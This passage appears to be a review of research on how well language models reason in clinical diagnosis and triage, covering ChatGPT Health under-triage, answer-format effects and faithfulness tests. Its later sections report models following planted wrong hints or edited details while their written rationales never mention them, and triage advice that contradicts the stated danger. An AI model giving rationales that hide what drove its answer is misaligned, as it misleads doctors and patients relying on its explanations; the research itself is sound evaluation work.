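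Part of the models' deficit may come from how they use the scale. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, analysed three tests taken by students, residents and expert panels. People at every level tended to avoid the ends of the scale, and panel members chose −2 or +2 for 18% to 32% of their answers. A model that shares the experts' opinion but expresses it more strongly will therefore lose marks. The scale's wording can matter as well. In Lubarsky and colleagues' example, +2 means "certain or almost certain", which is a much stronger claim than "much more likely".

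They also calculated the score for answering 0 to every question. It was between 52% and 53% on all three tests, and on one of them it slightly beat the average student's score. Gemini's 52.1% is about the same, although McCoy and colleagues used different questions, on which answering 0 throughout might score higher or lower. Marking only whether a model moved in the right direction would help to separate poor judgement from an overconfident use of the scale.

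### Following real emergency patients

In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) built a version of the test from the records of a large emergency department. An emergency doctor turned each of 194 patients' notes into a case with three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model receives a finding that bears on one of the diagnoses, chooses a number from −2 to +2, and ranks all the diagnoses again. Two more emergency doctors independently scored all 787 steps, and a third settled their disagreements.

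Fournier and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people and warn against following one patient through a series of questions, because the answers then depend on one another. Mehandru and colleagues follow each patient on purpose, since that is how doctors work. Their two-doctor panel is harder to defend. The doctors gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, so at many steps the "correct" answer was not the only one an emergency doctor had considered reasonable.

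The study compares the models' shifts with the doctors' using a weighted kappa, which counts an answer of +1 as a much smaller error than −2 when the doctors answered +2. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 0.54. These scores are hard to judge because the study does not report the kappa between the two doctors. For the final ranking of the diagnoses, the correlation between the doctors was 0.77, while the models' correlation with the agreed ranking was at most 0.63.

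Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025 and since superseded, took the test with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.2, but it made Claude's rankings slightly worse, lowering their average correlation with the doctors from 0.636 to 0.591. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than the one by Rao and colleagues because it compares each model with itself. Mehandru and colleagues did not vary how long the models reasoned, so longer reasoning might still have helped.

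Claude also committed itself more often with reasoning, choosing a number other than 0 at 737 steps, compared with 418 without reasoning. Its rankings moved in the direction of its own scores less often when it reasoned. Overcommitment does not affect all reasoning models equally, since GPT-5.2 showed no such change and chose 0 slightly more often with reasoning.

Surprisingly, the models became less accurate as they received more information about each case. Over the first three steps, which cover almost the same patients, all eight models ranked the correct diagnosis first less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 71.1% to 62.2%, and GPT-5.2 from 73.2% to 70.5%. Mehandru and colleagues think that early mistakes probably carry forward. Each prompt included the model's previous ranking, which could easily have biased the model toward repeating it.

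That would be a fairly literal case of premature closure, but another of the study's results counts against it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning chose the right diagnosis 61.9% of the time when it was given all the evidence at once, with no earlier ranking, and 70.1% of the time after going through the steps. Six of the other seven models also did better with the steps. The prompt with all the evidence allowed no explanation, which may have lowered the models' scores. Running the steps again with the previous ranking deleted would be a more direct test.

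In another experiment, the models received a doctor's one-sentence explanation of each finding. The score of GPT-5.2 with reasoning rose from 70.1% to 85.6%, and to 88.1% when it could also see the explanations from earlier steps. Mehandru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may lack skill in weighing evidence more than they lack medical knowledge. But one of the printed explanations calls pulmonary embolism "the least likely diagnosis", which reveals part of the ranking. The team acknowledges that the explanations may have helped by pointing to what mattered.

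The paper also describes a case in which GPT-5.2 reached the correct diagnosis after shifting its opinion the wrong way at intermediate steps.

### Comparing the shape of the reasoning

Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, tried to compare models' reasoning without an expert's answer for each step. In March 2026, five models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) diagnosed 50 NEJM cases under three prompts, producing 750 written explanations. GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph, a network of findings and diagnoses joined by labelled links. In the aneurysm case, a link marked "supports" would run from "low blood pressure" to "leaking aneurysm". A formula scored the similarity of any two graphs from 0 to 1.

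Patel, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to know whether models have anything like the mental templates that experts are thought to reuse for similar patients. If they do, a model's graphs for two kidney diseases should resemble each other more than its graphs for a kidney disease and a skin disease. But the average similarity was almost the same for related cases (0.475) and unrelated ones (0.472).

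Patel also compared different models' graphs for the same patient. The average similarity was 0.488 when both models had the right diagnosis and 0.484 when both had the wrong one, a difference that was not significant. Patel concludes that accuracy and reasoning structure are separate aspects of a model's performance, so testing one reveals little about the other.

There is a serious possibility that the null result reflects the instrument's inability to detect a difference. When Patel randomly shuffled the labels in the graphs, which destroys their medical meaning, the average similarity was still 0.466. Two models that correctly diagnosed the same patient scored only 0.022 higher. In the comparisons between patients, about 89% of the score came from the general form of the graphs, such as the mix of link types, and only about 0.3% came from shared findings and diagnoses.

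Part of the trouble is that the formula compares labels, so "low blood pressure" and "hypotension" count as different findings. Patel tried a more flexible matching method, but it changed little. When GPT-5.4 converted the same explanation twice, the two graphs scored only 0.43 on their medical content alone. With so little overlap between graphs of the same explanation, it will be difficult to detect similarities between different ones.

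The conversion seems accurate. Patel checked 30 graphs against the explanations and found 98.4% of the links correct. The comparison afterwards is the weak point.

Even a perfect measure of similarity could not show whether good reasoning leads to right diagnoses, because models can reason alike and still reason badly. Two models that are both misled by the old kidney stone will produce similar graphs and the same wrong diagnosis, while two that find the aneurysm may get there by different sound routes. Pairs with the right diagnosis could therefore have the same similarity scores as pairs with the wrong one, even if good reasoning made a right diagnosis much more likely.

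Patel had 1,112 pairs of graphs, enough to rule out all but a tiny difference in the score, so sample size is not the problem it was with o1-preview's cannot-miss diagnoses. But it is doubtful that the score measures much of the reasoning. Patel describes the study only as evidence against templates that these graphs can detect, and calls for a more reliable method and a comparison with doctors.

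### Does a weak differential matter if the final diagnosis is right?

The models' early lists of possible diagnoses were incomplete, but according to Mass General Brigham, all 21 models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information.

But in that study, the models received the next batch of information regardless of their answers. A model might list only a kidney stone and a pulled muscle for the man with pain in his side, then correctly name a leaking aneurysm when the next stage provides a scan showing it. In a clinic that relied on the model, nobody would have had a reason to order that scan. The high score for final diagnoses therefore measures how well models interpret tests that a competent doctor has already chosen.

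Some treatment also starts before the diagnosis is known. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lungs may give a blood thinner while waiting for a scan, but the drug could kill a patient who is bleeding from an aneurysm. The differential reminds the doctor of that danger. Peter Attia MD makes the related point that a broader list would have caught the cases in which the model's final diagnosis is wrong.

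Models are not always good at final diagnoses, either. When Mehandru and colleagues gave models real emergency notes with the diagnosis blacked out, the best model, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, named the exact diagnostic code for 39.9% of patients and the right category of disease for 45.1%. Both figures are far below 90%, although matching a code is a harsh test because doctors may code the same illness differently.

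However, an incomplete differential can still be useful, because it can contain the right disease and lead to the right test without matching the manual's key. Under the strict marking used by Rao and colleagues, omitting a pulled muscle counts as much as omitting an aneurysm, even though only the aneurysm could kill the patient. Other studies have also found that models do well early in a case. o1 included the eventual diagnosis more often than two internists when emergency patients had only just arrived, and MAI-DxO solved 83% of its difficult cases even though it had to choose its own tests.

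So neither the failure rate of over 80% at the start of a case nor the 90% success rate at the end shows whether the models are safe. A better evaluation would give a model only the results of the tests it asked for, as SDBench does, and count the dangerous conditions it had failed to consider by the time someone had to act.

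## When the explanation and the advice disagree: the ChatGPT Health triage test

Triage is the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. A model can under-triage a patient, advising less urgent care than they need, because it failed to identify the dangerous condition. It can also identify the danger correctly and then give advice that does not match it.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports several responses of this kind from ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. The team, at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it from 9 to 11 January. Their study log lists the underlying model as a version of GPT-5 mini with reasoning. OpenAI keeps updating the product, so the results describe the version tested that week.

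The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport.

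Each response had to contain an explanation of at most 150 words, then a letter, then a confidence score. The letters meant monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C) and go to the emergency room now (D). The prompt told the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had decided the correct letter for each vignette in advance, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

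### Where the 52% comes from

The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). All 33 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The subtitle of You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* wrongly describes this as over 50% "told to stay home".

Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. In ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat so fast that the blood turns acidic, which can be fatal. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team also tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January.

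| Under-triaged responses | With objective findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% is the average of a very bad result for asthma (88%) and a much better one for ketoacidosis (16%). Replacing the asthma attack with a stroke would have given 8%. Pooling all six scenarios gives 17%, but that number also means little, because it depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

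A reviewer in the study's *Peer Review File* added that the 16 conditions barely changed the output, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The 64 responses are closer to repeated measurements of two emergencies than to a sample of 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that the tool recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. This is a hypothesis based on only two scenarios, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested it on other conditions. The less clear-cut cases offer some support. In 12 other scenarios, the physicians accepted either C or D, and the tool chose C, the less urgent option, 73% of the time. But it sometimes overestimated urgency too, recommending a doctor's visit in 83 of 128 responses for patients who could safely stay at home.

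### Two explanations that end in the wrong letter

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. In the version with objective findings, the patient can blow out air at only about 60% of the usual rate and has slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. People in an asthma attack breathe fast, which normally lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring.

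The study's supplement quotes one response to this case, which gave the letter C. According to its explanation, the patient is "not currently in obvious respiratory failure", because he can speak in full sentences and isn't using his neck muscles to breathe, "but this is unstable and needs prompt treatment".

The ketoacidosis patient is 23, has type 1 diabetes, and is very thirsty and mildly nauseous. Her blood results are borderline, with a pH of 7.31 and a ketone level of 2.8. Doctors usually diagnose ketoacidosis at a pH below 7.3 and a ketone level of at least 3.0. In one response, the explanation describes the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", then adds that she is alert, keeping down sips of water and getting enough oxygen, and the letter given is again C.

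In the words of Ramaswamy and colleagues, the model identified the warning sign in the asthma case and then "rationalized it away". Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) goes further, with the claim that the tool "often" recognised dangerous findings and still reassured the patient. The study gives no count to support "often". The supplement prints excerpts from only five of the 28 under-triaged asthma responses. It does print all five for ketoacidosis. Four of those name the condition, and all five mention something reassuring. (The prompts described four of these five patients as Black. Across all the clear urgent and emergency cases, the difference by race was small and not significant, but the study could not rule out an important one.)

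The reasoning may have been sound and only the choice of letter wrong. That fits the ketoacidosis response well. Even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency, because it can worsen within hours and the patient needs insulin and fluids under supervision. A doctor who read only the explanation would send her to hospital. The response lacks the step from the diagnosis to its urgency, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the model handled ketoacidosis as ordinary high blood sugar.

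The asthma response looks more like a fault in the reasoning itself, which gives reassuring signs too much weight. Speaking in full sentences is evidence that the patient is not in respiratory failure now, but poor evidence about how the patient will be tonight. Taking the absence of respiratory failure as reassuring leads fairly naturally to C. In their reply to the reviewers, the team wrote that the model appeared to be waiting for the emergency to become undeniable. Even so, the phrase "unstable and needs prompt treatment" fits poorly with advice that allows a two-day wait.

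Reassuring signs may also have contributed to the errors in the ketoacidosis case. With symptoms and history alone, the tool recommended the emergency room all 16 times. The errors appeared only when the vignette included blood results, including normal potassium and normal creatinine (a measure of kidney function), which several explanations cited as reassuring. Neither result makes ketoacidosis safe to leave untreated. This is only a hint, because it comes from one scenario and the objective findings slightly reduced the errors in the asthma case.

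Software could compare each explanation with its triage letter and flag a response that names ketoacidosis but advises waiting. It would miss an explanation that wrongly plays down the danger, because the letter agrees with it. Catching that error takes someone who knows what a patient's ability to speak in full sentences does and does not rule out.

### How much depends on the answer format

The answer scale had no letter for "today". A model recommending that the patient be seen within hours had to choose between the emergency room now and a wait of up to two days, so the scale may explain part of the mismatch between explanation and letter.

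A reviewer had suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had limited it to fixed letters so that nobody would have to interpret its responses. They had not tried other wordings, and they added the forced choice to their limitations. An OpenAI spokesperson made a broader objection, telling Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would probably go no better, because patients leave things out. But a chatbot can ask for missing information, and the study did not allow that.

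In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, first posted in March and since revised, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the format affects the results. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested other models. Their two experiments used two question banks, eleven model configurations and six formats.

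The first experiment used 17 new scenarios, and its most striking result came from an asthma case. When required to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When these three models could answer in free text, all 75 responses recommended emergency care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

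In the second experiment, the team ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (newer models have replaced all three). They compared the original prompt with three variations. Two model judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
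| Original wording, answered in free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, one letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text made the models look worse. The judges gave a C to every free-text answer that counted as under-triage, but many of these answers were better advice than the letter suggests. For the ketoacidosis patient with no test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The judges scored the main recommendation, "today", and ignored the rest. About 60% of all free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

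Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that when a rate moves from 17% to 50% while the clinical advice stays the same, the change comes from the measurement. But the models wrote new responses for each format, so the experiment cannot show that the advice stayed the same, as the revised paper acknowledges. For the asthma patient with objective findings, for example, all 12 one-letter answers were D, but the judges gave a D to only 7 or 8 of the 12 free-text answers to the same message. Some models may actually have given less urgent advice in their free-text answers.

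The 17% also isn't fairly comparable with the original 52%, because the six models were tested in only one of the 16 conditions, with no relative playing down the symptoms and no obstacle to care. In that condition, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes. The other conditions can change the results a lot. In a smaller test of the original ketoacidosis prompts without blood results, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency room in all eight prompts that had no comment from family or friends, but in only one of the eight that included such a comment.

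The format can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors either. On the original prompt, with the same four letters, the six models sent the asthma patient with objective findings to the emergency room in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), including two members of the original team, ran the same benchmark on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that looks up medical sources before answering. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) report in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. At least in January, ChatGPT Health seems to have had a problem specific to it.

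By contrast, nearly every model chose C for the asthma patient with no test results. On the original prompt, the six models chose D in 4 of 12 runs, and ChatGPT Health chose it in 1 of 16. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ask whether the label is right. Their clinician, who has worked in emergency departments and telephone triage, did not think the emergency room was the only defensible advice for someone who can still speak in full sentences after four doses of an inhaler.

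That is one doctor's opinion against three who worked from asthma guidelines, and it would take a larger panel of emergency doctors to settle the disagreement. The label is harder to dispute in the version with objective findings, because the patient's carbon dioxide is raised. Accepting C for both asthma vignettes would leave only the five ketoacidosis responses as errors.

### Psychiatric emergencies

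Urgency is harder to judge from test results in psychiatry, so a model has to infer it from the patient's account. In spring 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 112 psychiatric vignettes that GPT-5.4 had written and a psychiatrist had checked. Each chatbot received one long message from the patient or a relative and returned a triage letter on a similar scale, with a short rationale, next steps and a confidence rating.

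The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), choosing C each time. Two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, made 14 of the 23 errors, and seven chatbots made none. Of all the wrong letters in the study, 97% were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate urgency the most. GPT-5.4, for example, missed no emergencies but chose the right letter only 43% of the time, averaged over the four levels of urgency.

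The chatbots gave high confidence ratings to all 23 under-triage errors, but they also gave them to 95.6% of all their answers. Even if confidence were unrelated to correctness, there would be about a 36% chance that all 23 errors had a high rating. The ratings therefore carry almost no information, which is a reason to ignore them. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores were no more informative. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant once Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette.

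Weilnhammer and colleagues also read the rationale behind each of the 23 errors, which gives a rough count of the two faults seen in the asthma and ketoacidosis responses. In at least four cases, the rationale plainly contradicted the chosen letter. Two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care for a confused, hypothermic man with a head injury but chose C. Llama 4 Maverick also chose C after describing an immediate risk from someone who had tried to force his way into a neighbour's home with a knife.

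In most of the other 19, the chatbot noted a severe decline in its rationale but then gave too much weight to the absence of other signs, such as a suicidal plan or current violence. This is the same kind of error as giving too much weight to "still speaking in full sentences". Seven of the 15 chatbots made it with a panicking patient who had hardly eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone.

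By this count, misplaced reassurance is several times more common than outright contradiction. But the researchers knew every response they read was an error, and they did not audit the correct ones, so nobody knows how often similar reasoning led to the right letter. Their prompt also listed the letter before the rationale, which may have led some models to generate a rationale to fit the letter. ChatGPT Health had to write its explanation first, but neither order guarantees a faithful explanation.

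The answer format mattered much less here than in the experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of the emergencies when they gave a one-sentence recommendation, compared with 94.4% when they chose from lettered options.

ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent in psychiatric cases, in a way that someone grading only the explanation and the letter would miss. Separately from the text of its answers, the product can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective findings, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For one patient, who had a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which have no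 bearing on the risk of suicide.

### Checking that the advice follows from the risks

To catch errors like these, a grader should check that the recommendation follows from the risks in the rationale. For the ketoacidosis response, the grader would list the dangers in the explanation, look up how urgently each needs care under the guidelines, and compare the highest urgency with the triage letter the response gave. The response fails because ketoacidosis needs emergency care and C is a less urgent level.

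Grading the asthma response takes a further step, because its explanation already understates the danger. The grader should ask whether each reassuring sign rules out the danger or only shows that the worst has not happened yet.

To help tell the two faults apart, doctors could read the 33 explanations from the under-triaged emergencies, with the letters and vignettes hidden, and decide how urgently each patient needs care. If they answered "emergency room now", the explanation was adequate and the letter contradicted it, but if they answered "within two days", the explanation itself was misleading. The original team planned to publish every response, so this study would cost little to run.

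Some researchers already score a model's advice separately from whether the model recognized the danger. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) did this for questions about breathing problems, with 50 high-risk responses from each model.

| High-risk responses (of 50) | Recognised every warning sign | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
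| ChatGPT-5.5 | 44 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 34 | 11 |

The models that recognised more of the warning signs also gave safer advice, but these totals don't show whether the unsafe responses missed any signs. All four of ChatGPT-5.5's under-triaged responses might have missed a sign, or all four might have recognised every sign and still recommended waiting. Finding out would require counting the under-triaged responses that recognised every sign.

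A model judge could do much of this checking, though someone would have to test it against doctors first. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade two triage tools on qualities such as the appropriateness of the recommendation. The model's scores had an average correlation of only about 0.19 with clinicians' scores, partly because the clinicians gave one tool nearly full marks on everything, which left little variation to match. Judging whether "within 24 to 48 hours" fits "ketoacidosis" is also a narrower task than rating a whole response.

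Consistency between the explanation and the advice is not enough, because a model can achieve it by leaving out the danger. If the explanation had never mentioned ketoacidosis, it would have agreed with the letter C, but the patient would have been worse informed. A developer who rewarded only agreement could train a model to omit risks in this way. In the aneurysm case, an explanation that mentions only a kidney stone is consistent with advice to get a scan next week, but the man could bleed to death before the appointment. Graders therefore also need a marking key that lists the risks and the right level of urgency.

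## Does the written reasoning drive the answer? Two tests that alter the evidence

To test whether a rationale is faithful, a researcher has to change the case, for example by deleting the doctor's "?aneurysm", and run the model again. The researcher can also blank out evidence that the rationale cites, such as the man's low blood pressure, or add a misleading remark to the note and see whether the rationale mentions it.

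If deleting a fact doesn't change the advice, the model may have ignored that fact or had enough other evidence. The result is clearer when an edit changes the advice but the rationale never mentions the edited evidence. Two 2026 studies report both kinds of result, but their best-known numbers come from cases where the advice stayed the same.

### Blanking out the evidence

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (March 2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 MedQA questions. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps and a final answer letter. For each step, the model had to quote the exact words of the question that the step relied on. The team then ran the question again for each step, with only that step's quotation replaced by "REDACTED". If the letter changed, they counted the step as causal.

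Causal density is the share of a question's steps that are causal, averaged over all the questions. One of the study's questions is about a six-month-old boy with Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The rationale has three steps, which quote his "recurrent bacterial infections", his "light-colored skin and silver hair", and a description of microbes inside large bubbles in his white blood cells. Suppose blanking out the third quotation changes the answer, but blanking out either of the others does not. The share for this question is 1/3, or 0.33. If a second question has five steps and none is causal, the causal density for the two questions is 0.17.

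Across all 100 questions, causal density was 0.10 for GPT-5, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude, so blanking out one piece of cited evidence changed the answer about one time in ten.

The team blanked out words in the question, not in the rationale, and the model then answered the altered question from scratch. The experiment therefore tests whether the model needed the evidence it cited, but not whether the written steps led to the answer.

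Jiang and colleagues call this study the closest partial solution so far to grading faithfulness in medicine, but they note that it is small and limited to multiple-choice questions.

### Why most deletions change nothing

After the team blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" in the boy's case, the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections", so the model lost almost no information. The other two clues each point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, and none of the other four options would explain silver hair. A good doctor would give the same answer after any one of the three deletions, so the doctor's causal density would be zero.

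The same is true of the aneurysm. Without the fainting, the man is still an older smoker with sudden pain and low blood pressure, so the fainting can be unnecessary for the diagnosis even if the model used it.

Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the evidence, and they suggest deleting several steps together. That would be a much better test, because if a model still chose Chediak-Higashi with all three clues gone, the clues could hardly be the reason for its answer.

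Their other argument from this experiment is weaker because it compares percentages of two groups of very different sizes. They report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as a sign that the rationales were written after the fact. For GPT-5, deletions corrected 31% of the 8 wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the 92 right ones, so about 2.5 answers were gained and 4.6 lost. By the same calculation, Claude gained about 2 and lost 9.5, and Gemini gained 2.4 and lost 8. Deletions did more harm than good in all three models, as one would expect if the evidence mattered.

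Some of the changed answers may also have been unrelated to the deletions. The team used the models' default settings, which allow answers to vary between runs, and did not run unaltered questions twice as a control.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) shows this problem more clearly. It reports a similar test of six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on 150 MedQA questions. Deleting a concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this the "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

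A simpler explanation is that wrong answers tend to be unstable. Bolla and colleagues also ran each question ten times, and found that the more often a model repeated the same answer, the less often a deletion changed it (rank correlation −0.47). On the questions where MedGemma was least consistent, 90% of deletions changed its answer. A model that is split between two options may change its answer after any edit, or without one, and this method counts every change as evidence of faithfulness. A program that picked one of five letters at random would change its answer 80% of the time, and so would look far more faithful than any of the six models.

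### A hint that the rationale leaves out

Afolabi and colleagues ran another experiment that gives clearer results. They added a false hint to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" when B was wrong. The model had to give two to four sentences of reasoning and then the letter of its answer.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
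| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Followed the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The questions differed only in the hint, so we know the hint caused the wrong answers. Yet the rationales from GPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned it. This is the clearest evidence of unfaithful rationales in the two studies.

Claude's rationales were more informative, but its answers were no safer. It followed the wrong hint in 41 of the 51 cases where it mentioned the hint and in 39 of the 49 where it did not, about 80% in both groups. When the hint was right, Claude's accuracy rose to 100%, and none of its 100 rationales mentioned the hint.

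The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a doctor's guess would change these models' answers. A line that states the correct answer is a much stronger hint than a guess like "?aneurysm", and it is somewhat reasonable for a model trained to follow instructions to rely on it. GPT-5 and Gemini also produce a hidden chain of thought, which may have mentioned the hint, although a doctor using them would not have seen it.

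The rates of mention also depend on how researchers detect them. Afolabi and colleagues searched for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they would have missed a rationale that referred to "the answer provided". They checked a sample by hand and treat their figures as minimums. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared several detectors on the same responses. For sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, a keyword search found mentions in 96.8% of responses and a model judge in only 53.9%. Rates also vary by type of hint. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they ranged from 36.4% to 71.8% and were highest for hints that appealed to authority.

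A subtler cue had almost no effect. Before the test question, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three solved examples in which the answer was always B. When B was the wrong answer to the test question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. This kind of pattern had influenced older models in a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. The rationales never mentioned the pattern, which was not a fault because the pattern had not influenced the answers.

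### What physicians and laypeople noticed

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from a Reddit forum. The raters did not know which model had written each reply.

The physicians gave GPT-5 the highest average for accuracy, 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The gap was larger for completeness, where GPT-5 averaged 4.19 and Gemini 2.98. But all three models averaged between 4.0 and 4.1 for logical consistency, so the physicians rated Claude and Gemini as less accurate than GPT-5 but about as logically consistent.

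The laypeople found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand (4.20) and GPT-5's the hardest (3.83), the reverse of the physicians' ranking for accuracy. They trusted GPT-5 (3.98) and Claude (3.91) almost equally. Among GPT-5's own replies, those that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

These comparisons are rough. The reliability of the five physicians' average rating was 0.49, which implies only about 0.16 for a single physician. The physicians also read only the replies, so they were grading expressed reasoning and could not have detected an influence that the text left out. The abstract nevertheless describes them as assessing faithfulness.

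### From acute to chronic mountain sickness

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues changed clinical details instead of deleting them. They collected about 364,000 responses from 14 models, mostly to questions from four medical benchmarks. Eleven of the models were small open ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. All 14 are far behind the best models of late 2026.

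Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, "Which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness?" The model reasoned through the question and correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Acute mountain sickness comes on soon after a climb, while the chronic form affects people who have lived at high altitude for years and have too many red blood cells. In its new chain of thought, the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", went through the treatment for the acute form, and chose acetazolamide again.

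The answer is defensible because doctors sometimes also use acetazolamide for the chronic form. But the written reasoning is about the wrong disease, and a doctor could see that by comparing it with the question, without any experiment.

Xu and colleagues used the chain-decoupling rate to measure how often this happens. It is the share of edits after which the chain does not mention the new detail and the answer stays the same. They calculated it from 10,615 edits that changed the patient's age or sex, reversed a finding (for example, "reports fever" became "does not report fever"), or changed the severity.

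| After the edit | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention it | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The 72.9% figure covers only the eleven open models, because the team did not store the chains of the other three. Individual models ranged from 26% to 96%. A model judge that looked for the meaning of the new detail, rather than the word itself, gave a similar overall rate of 74.3%.

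This number is less alarming than it looks, because an unchanged answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions, and the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Xu and colleagues reply that a faithful chain should still reflect the change, which is fair when "acute" becomes "chronic". But probably more than half of the edits changed only the patient's age or sex, which often has no bearing on the answer. The reasoning behind a choice of antibiotic for a skin infection, for example, need not mention the patient's sex. Some of the edited questions also made little sense. One clinician considered 27% of the edited questions invalid, and the other considered 6% invalid.

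The answers that changed are better evidence. They make up 19.5% of the total, and in 85% of them the chain did not mention the new detail. The open models ran at a setting that should give the same output every time, so the edit almost certainly caused the change. These chains, like the rationales that omitted a hint, left out something that had altered the answer.

The two clinicians examined 75 changed answers, and both judged the same 10 harmful. In one, changing the patient's age or sex led the model to classify an illness resembling sepsis as non-urgent. If the rationale did not mention age or sex, the doctor reading it would have no warning that either had affected the answer.

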